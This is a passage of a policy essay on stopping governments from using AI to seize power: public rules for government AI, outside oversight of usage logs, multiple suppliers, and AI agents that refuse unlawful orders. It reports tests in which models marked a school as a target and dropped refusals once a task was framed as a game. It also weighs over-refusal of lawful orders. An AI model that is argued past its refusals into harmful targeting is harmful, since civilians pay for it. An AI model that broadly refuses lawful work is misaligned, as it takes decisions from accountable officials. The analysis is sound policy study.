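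Published rules for how government AI must behave would make it harder to install systems that openly obey one person. Forethought suggests prohibiting government AI from serving partisan interests and prohibiting any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. If the rules are public, judges and opposition parties can object before a system goes into use. But a system may not follow its published rules, and much military AI is secret.

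Someone outside the chain of command would have to check how government agencies use AI. Some of the necessary records may already exist. The government version of Claude gives users' requests a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring system can't block requests. An inspector who reported to Congress could read the scores, unless the agency had switched the scoring off.

Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a secret loyalty in one company's model and against a supplier that threatens to withdraw its service. Forethought recommends it especially for military AI. Having several suppliers does not restrain the government itself, and it may help a government that wants to abuse AI, because a company's refusal matters less when others are ready to replace it. Hegseth made this point to Amodei. Having several suppliers would restrain a government only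 if all of them had to follow the same legal limits.

Courts, legislatures and civil society would also need strong AI of their own to examine what the executive was doing and respond in time. This helps most against an elected leader who takes power gradually. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities among several independent groups for this reason. A legislature should have its own contracts and budget for AI, because if it depended on the executive's purchasing office, it could lose access just when it needed it. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to offer its government model to all three branches, but the agreement was with the General Services Administration, the executive branch agency that buys for the federal government. After Trump's order, that agency immediately suspended Anthropic's models from its AI platform. Even with secure access, better analysis would not help an opposition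 that had no votes in the legislature and no court willing to hear its case.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The remaining proposal would restore a subordinate's ability to refuse orders, which automation removes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent has an independent duty to obey the law, so an employer can't escape responsibility by ordering an employee to break it. If AI agents had the same duty, a president who replaced officials with AI would still have subordinates that might refuse an illegal order.

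Current models are far from refusing reliably. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports on tests that year in which the testing company Vals asked leading models to identify targets in simulated battlefield scenarios. The models rarely refused, and researchers could often persuade those that did by presenting the task as a game. Claude Opus 5.5 marked a primary school as a military target in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said such use broke its rules. The results support Amodei's claim that AI is not ready for autonomous weapons, but they also show that Anthropic was selling a model that did not reliably refuse to identify targets.

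Requiring AI systems to obey the law would leave a large gap in protection, even if they complied perfectly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale. For example, a person can harmlessly read someone's public posts, but an AI system could read everyone's and compile a file on each of them. Much of the law also depends on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that to a machine. An AI system that refused only unlawful orders would have met the Pentagon's request to have Claude for "all lawful uses", but it would not have resolved Anthropic's objection to surveillance.

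The most serious objection to AI systems that refuse orders is that they take decisions away from elected officials. Voters can't remove a model or the engineers who trained it, as they can a president. The law is also often uncertain. An AI system asked in March 2026 to carry out Hegseth's two designations would have had to guess that one court would strike down the first in August and that another would uphold the second in September.

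If the system refused every order it judged more likely illegal than not, it would refuse many lawful ones. Suppose officials give government AI a million orders a day, ten of them unlawful, and it classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It would refuse nearly all the unlawful orders, but also about 10,000 lawful ones, which would be too many for any government to work. If the system refused only in very clear cases, so that it blocked one lawful order in a million, officials would face about one wrongful refusal a day. It would then miss some unlawful orders, though probably not the most blatant, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote.

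The objection is therefore weak against AI that refuses only a few plainly illegal acts, though it is strong against AI that polices every legal detail. No elected official has the authority to give an unlawful order, so refusing one takes nothing away from voters. A refusal also doesn't have to be final, because the official could take a doubtful order to a judge or ask human staff to carry it out. If the order went to human staff, a would-be dictator would again need people's cooperation.

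Who writes the list of forbidden acts matters as much as what is on it. If suppliers wrote it, their leaders would gain a veto over the state. If the president wrote it, it would restrain everyone except the president. Congress could write the list and make it public, and independent testers could check each supplier's model against it. The law would also have to require outside approval for retraining a model to remove its refusals, since a leader planning to give illegal orders would want them removed first.
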